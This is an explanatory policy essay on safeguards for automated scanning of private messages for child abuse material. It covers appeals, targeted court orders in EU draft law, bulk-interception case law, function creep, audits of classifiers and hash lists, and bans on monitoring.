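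The largest platforms reversed 39 per cent of the decisions that users complained about, so their reviewers don't uphold every decision. This is only modestly reassuring in CSAM cases, where reversals are much rarer and a reviewer may fear that letting an abuser go would be the worse mistake.

Companies could reduce the problem by hiding the software's decision from the person who reviews the appeal, or by adding known false alarms to the queue to see which reviewers catch them. The DSA requires neither. It bans companies from deciding complaints by software alone, but a company could comply by having an employee spend five seconds approving the software's decision.

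### After the police have the report

Restoring a post undoes most of the damage from removing it, unless the post was about an election that has since taken place. A police report is harder to reverse. If the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported is innocent, a successful appeal to the company could not undo his weeks in custody.

Review can therefore fully protect flagged people only if it comes before the report. The EU's 2026 regulation requires this order for suspected grooming and new CSAM. When a threat of violence seems imminent, there may be little time for review.

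A later correction can still limit the harm if the police act on it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2022 that of the 4,192 referrals Ireland's police received from NCMEC in 2020, 471 turned out not to involve child abuse material. It also reported that the police had kept the personal data of people they had cleared. A law could require companies to tell the police when they reverse a decision, and require the police to delete the file unless they have other grounds for suspicion. It would also need to make companies reconsider a ban when the police clear someone, as they cleared Mark.

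## Audits, court approval and limits on use

People who never learn that software flagged them can't appeal, but other safeguards can protect them without a complaint. A judge can decide whom the authorities may monitor, rules can limit how anyone uses the material, and an auditor can look for mistakes afterwards.

### Searching only suspects

In the EU talks on child abuse, the European Parliament wants orders aimed at particular people instead of searches of everyone's messages. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* describes the version it adopted in 2023, under which time-limited orders could cover individuals or groups if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a link to abuse.

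Cyprus, which held the Council's presidency in the first half of 2026, drafted a compromise that shows how this might work. A note of 26 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), sets out the steps:

1. A national authority has clear indications that particular users are connected with CSAM or grooming, and that they used the service for it in the past 12 months.
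2. The authority sends the company a draft request with its reasons, the users, the duration and the indicators to search for, such as fingerprints of known images.
3. The company comments and submits a plan for the search. A new agency, the EU Centre, can comment too.
4. If the authority still wants the order, it applies to a court or an independent administrative body.
5. The company searches those users' content for up to 24 months for CSAM, or 12 months for grooming.

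The users would not have to be suspects in a criminal investigation. In comments that the Council of the EU collected under the same title that June, Estonia asked how a state could lawfully monitor someone's private messages for two years without opening criminal proceedings. France wanted an order to stay in force, with no set end date, until the company showed that the risk had gone.

Governments that favour scanning object that targeted orders would miss offenders nobody knows about. France wrote that the police identify the overwhelming majority of online abusers through new material. Suppose a man films himself abusing a child and sends the video to one friend, and neither man has a record or will complain. A classifier might flag the video that day, but a targeted order would require somebody to suspect him already. Once somebody did, the police could probably get a warrant for his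 phone. France saw no clear advantage in targeted orders over the powers courts already have.

Critics of targeting raise a good objection, but they overlook that a classifier's flags are more likely to be correct when it scans only suspects' files. In the Microsoft example, only 0.24 per cent of the classifier's flags were correct. If 1 per cent of the files belonging to a group of suspects were CSAM, 90 per cent of its flags on those files would be correct. That is a reason to let targeted orders cover new material, as the Parliament's original mandate did. The Parliament's negotiators now want to restrict the orders to known images, which would rule out classifiers in the one setting where their flags would usually be correct.

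Targeted orders would help most where the police can link a group to abuse but lack the evidence for a warrant against each member. If one subscriber to a channel has shared CSAM, an order might cover the other 5,000. Such orders are also the closest to mass scanning. Finland warned that an order against a closed group could reach a very large number of users, and that a single user's report might be enough to trigger one. The board of EU privacy regulators, the EDPB (2024), found that the Parliament's text did not fully resolve the problem of indiscriminate monitoring.

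The compromise also lists companies' own searches among the sources of "clear indications", so the orders would partly rely on the untargeted searches that the Parliament wants to avoid. According to Alexandersson (2026), in *Chat Control 2*, governments are also split, with some opposing orders against specific users and others opposing orders that lead to scanning everyone.

### How much a judge can check

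The American court that approves surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists refused 11 of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied that over three months in 2013, about a quarter of applications had changed substantially because of the court's questions.

Neither figure shows whether the applications were accurate. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general tried to check 29 of the FBI's applications against their supporting files. Four had no file, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The department later found almost all of these immaterial, but the judges couldn't have noticed them because they don't normally see the files.

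A judge who approves a scanner also has to assess its software. Finland complained that the draft EU law describes acceptable technology so generally that it is unclear how a court could do this. The law could help by requiring the authority to estimate how many of the scanner's flags will be wrong and to give its evidence.

### *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*

Monitoring without individual suspicion can also be lawful. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered a British programme, revealed by Snowden, that intercepted huge quantities of internet traffic. It held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have "end-to-end safeguards". (The phrase has nothing to do with encryption. It means safeguards from start to finish.)

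The court divided bulk interception into four stages, each more intrusive than the last. The agency collects and briefly stores communications, searches them with "selectors" such as email addresses, has analysts examine the results, and then keeps, uses or shares what they find. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset. The state must assess at every stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the work and review it afterwards. The law must also specify when the agency has to delete material and when it may share it.

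Britain failed in three ways: a minister had approved the warrants, the warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts could search for a named person without first getting approval inside the agency. By then Britain had replaced the law with one that requires a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's warrant.

For content scanning, the selector is whatever the software looks for. A judge can learn quite a lot from the description "fingerprints of known CSAM", although she can't see the pictures behind the fingerprints. She can learn more from a language model's written policy, because she can read all of it. Scanning with a language model is therefore the easiest technique to check as well as the easiest for those in power to widen, provided that the judge sees every change to the policy and that the model applies it as she would.

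Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who partly dissented, wrote that the court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". His complaint has merit because a programme could satisfy the court and still intercept nearly everyone's messages. EU law is stricter, as the EU's Court of Justice has held that general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. Meister reports that the Council's own lawyers rejected the Cypriot compromise because it still involved a general search of private communications.

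### When a system outgrows its purpose

Singapore's COVID-19 app, TraceTogether, is one documented case of function creep. In 2020 the government promised that the app's data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. Parliament then passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

A legal limit on use may not be enough. German law forbade the police to use data from Luca, an app that recorded visits to bars and restaurants. Police in Mainz obtained it anyway in late 2021 and contacted 21 people who had been at a restaurant where a man had a fatal fall. Germany's official Corona-Warn-App kept its records of encounters on people's phones, so the police had no central store to request.

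A British case is closer to content scanning. In 2004 the internet provider BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block web pages showing child abuse. In 2011 the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site for pirated films. Because BT already had the technology, the judge found that compliance would cost it little.

### Has PhotoDNA stayed within its purpose?

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find copies of known CSAM. Critics have long warned that governments would add political pictures to the lists it uses. No such case has been publicly documented in the United States, which, after so many years, supports its defenders. In an audit of NCMEC's list, the outside firm Concentrix checked more than half a million pictures and videos and found that 99.99 per cent met the American legal definition.

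But the technique has spread beyond CSAM. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist material. At first it covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list, but after the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019 the companies expanded it to include attackers' own videos and later manifestos. Microsoft has also adapted PhotoDNA to help adults stop intimate pictures of themselves from circulating. Few people would object to that use, but a terrorism list raises political questions that a CSAM list does not.

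The CSAM lists probably stayed narrow because the law defines the category tightly and because employees at several competing companies review the matches. Those employees would have noticed that a photo of a demonstration didn't belong. A system would lose that protection if it sent matches straight to the police or if its reviewers all answered to the same government.

### Limits on keeping and looking

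The law limits how long companies can keep material because people are tempted to find new uses for it later. Google, Meta and LinkedIn told the European Commission that they keep detected CSAM for at most 12 months. Someone needs to check that such limits are followed. In 2023 a British tribunal found that the security service MI5 had unlawfully held intercepted data for years because it didn't follow the rules on reviewing and deleting it. The tribunal also found that ministers had kept approving warrants without asking enough questions.

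Limits on access are meant to curb misuse by insiders. In 2005, on his first day with access to an NSA system, a member of the US military searched it for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A review of the search logs caught him four days later.

Larger abuses can last longer. A court opinion released in 2023 described 278,000 improper FBI searches of a foreign intelligence database, including some for people arrested during protests over the murder of George Floyd. After the FBI tightened its procedures, searches for Americans fell from nearly three million a year to about 119,000, although one very large hacking investigation had inflated the earlier figure.

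A Council of the EU note of 29 May 2026 asks governments whether companies should log every access to the data they keep. The EU Centre would have to log its own processing, show the logs to the EU's data protection supervisor on request, and delete them after three years. Regular inspections would be better, because a supervisor with no reason for suspicion may never ask to see the logs.

### What an auditor would need

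An auditor of a scanner needs at least four things: the *hash list*, with a way to check a sample of the pictures behind it; a *test set* of items whose correct labels she knows; the *thresholds* the company actually uses; and *logs* of every change to the list, the model or the policy. If she tests a classifier at a threshold of 0.9 but the company runs it at 0.8, she will undercount its false alarms.

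Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is fairly easy to measure. If 720 of 1,000 randomly chosen flags prove correct, precision is 72 per cent, give or take about three points. Recall, the share of CSAM that the scanner catches, is much harder to measure. At Microsoft's rate of CSAM, a scanner that missed a tenth of it would leave one missed item in every 3.7 million files, so an auditor would have to look through millions of private files to find one. The auditor therefore needs a test set with known examples, but few organisations may lawfully possess CSAM. An agency such as the EU Centre could run the tests.

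Existing audits are less thorough. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms pay for a yearly independent audit. A negative finding on one duty makes the overall opinion negative, so several platforms that complied with most of their duties still received negative opinions in the first reports, published in late 2024. But auditors often relied on the companies' own definitions of vague legal terms, and sometimes gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating. They mainly examined whether companies had the required procedures rather than how often a classifier is wrong. The audits also leave out private messaging.

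### Reports with the important numbers missing

The EU's temporary exception required companies to report the errors of each technology they used to scan private messages. None of the five companies in the European Commission's 2025 report used the standard form, which they said had arrived too late. The Commission adopted the form about two months before the 2024 reports were due and more than three years after the law. None of the companies gave separate error rates for each technology, and only LinkedIn and Microsoft said how many items they had processed. Without that number, nobody can calculate what share of innocent messages the other three flagged.

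Microsoft reported that it had reversed decisions on 34 items although no user had appealed. An auditor would ask how it discovered those mistakes and whether it had looked for others. Governments' reporting was also incomplete. Portugal supplied no figures on the reports its police had received, and several other countries left gaps. The Commission followed up on the missing data but still could not make the figures comparable.

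The May 2026 draft of the permanent law repeats the requirement to report the errors of "the different technologies used". This is likely to produce the same omissions unless regulators penalise them. The Commission's original proposal allowed fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Germany opposes extra duties on companies that scan voluntarily, even a requirement to notify the EU Centre beforehand. In its comments to the Council, it called voluntary scanning the only measure under discussion known to work and warned that new paperwork might make companies stop. That risk seems small for the biggest companies, which kept scanning in the spring of 2026 when it might have been illegal. A later proposal would make companies file "search plans" describing their technology and protection against errors. According to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, Germany's negotiators rejected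 these plans in advance because they couldn't tell what the term meant.

### Hash lists that outsiders can check

Cryptography could let the public check a hash list without seeing the pictures or the fingerprints. Suppose a list contains the fingerprints 12, 41, 52 and 90, sorted from lowest to highest. The company publishes a seal, a short code computed from the whole list that changes if anyone alters an entry. A newspaper fears that a government has added one of its photos, whose fingerprint is 47. The company can prove that 41 and 52 are next to each other on the sealed list, so 47 isn't on it.

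In 2023, Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer published more elaborate protocols for proving that a picture is not on the list without revealing the list's contents. The protocols also let several child-protection groups certify the list together, so that no group can add a picture alone, and guarantee that people eventually learn of false matches. Kulshrestha and Mayer had earlier built a scanner much like Apple's and warned publicly that governments could use it for other purposes.

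These proofs would address much of the worry about secret additions, but the newspaper has to guess which photo to ask about. They also don't work for classifiers, which have no list of entries. If a company published a seal for its model, outsiders would know when the model had changed but not what new content it could detect.

### Bans instead of safeguards

Some critics think safeguards make dangerous monitoring respectable. Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued in 2018 that facial recognition should be banned outright, because people would get used to it and its uses would keep growing regardless of the rules.

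Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which repeats a rule from 2000, already forbids governments from imposing a general duty on companies to monitor what users send or store. In 2011 the Court of Justice relied on the older rule to reject an order requiring a Belgian internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music. In 2019 it allowed courts to order Facebook to remove copies of a particular defamatory post, since Facebook could find these without judging each one afresh. Finland infers that compulsory searches of public content should focus on known CSAM. It also points out that a law can still require general monitoring even if it declares that it doesn't. The ban binds governments, so a company may still choose to scan everyone where other laws allow it.

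The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. One is inferring people's political opinions from biometric data, such as their faces. The ban doesn't cover inferring those opinions from what people write, which is far easier, although data protection law restricts it. The act also bans scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, which is one kind of function creep. The act doesn't apply to national security.

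Bans also need to be enforced. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020, then relaxed the ban in 2022 to allow searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that for about two years officers had received automatic alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned every passer-by. Journalists discovered this practice, which the city's own reporting rules had not revealed.

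A ban on all scanning of private messages would also end hash matching, which finds known abuse images with hardly any false alarms. The case for banning only scans for lawful political opinions is much stronger. Such a ban would not weaken child protection, and an auditor could check whether a company's lists and policies comply with it.

The table shows what each measure would achieve if it worked as intended. For targeted orders, it shows the effect on people who are not targets. It lists no measure as removing self-censorship, because that depends on whether people know about the safeguards and trust them.

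| Measure | Could remove | Would weaken | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted orders with a judge's approval | Coverage of nearly everyone, reading of content, no exit | Aim at opinion, self-censorship, no recourse | State power |
| Bulk monitoring with *Big Brother Watch* safeguards | None | Aim at opinion, self-censorship, no recourse | Coverage, reading, state power, no exit |
| Limits on purpose | Aim at opinion | Self-censorship | Coverage, reading, state power, no exit, no recourse |
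| Limits on retention and access | None | Aim at opinion, self-censorship | Coverage, reading, state power, no exit, no recourse |
| Independent audits and verifiable lists | None | Aim at opinion, self-censorship, no recourse | Coverage, reading, state power, no exit |
| Ban on general monitoring duties | None | Coverage, state power | Reading, aim at opinion, no exit, self-censorship, no recourse |
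| Ban on scanning for political opinions | Aim at opinion | Self-censorship | Coverage, reading, state power, no exit, no recourse |
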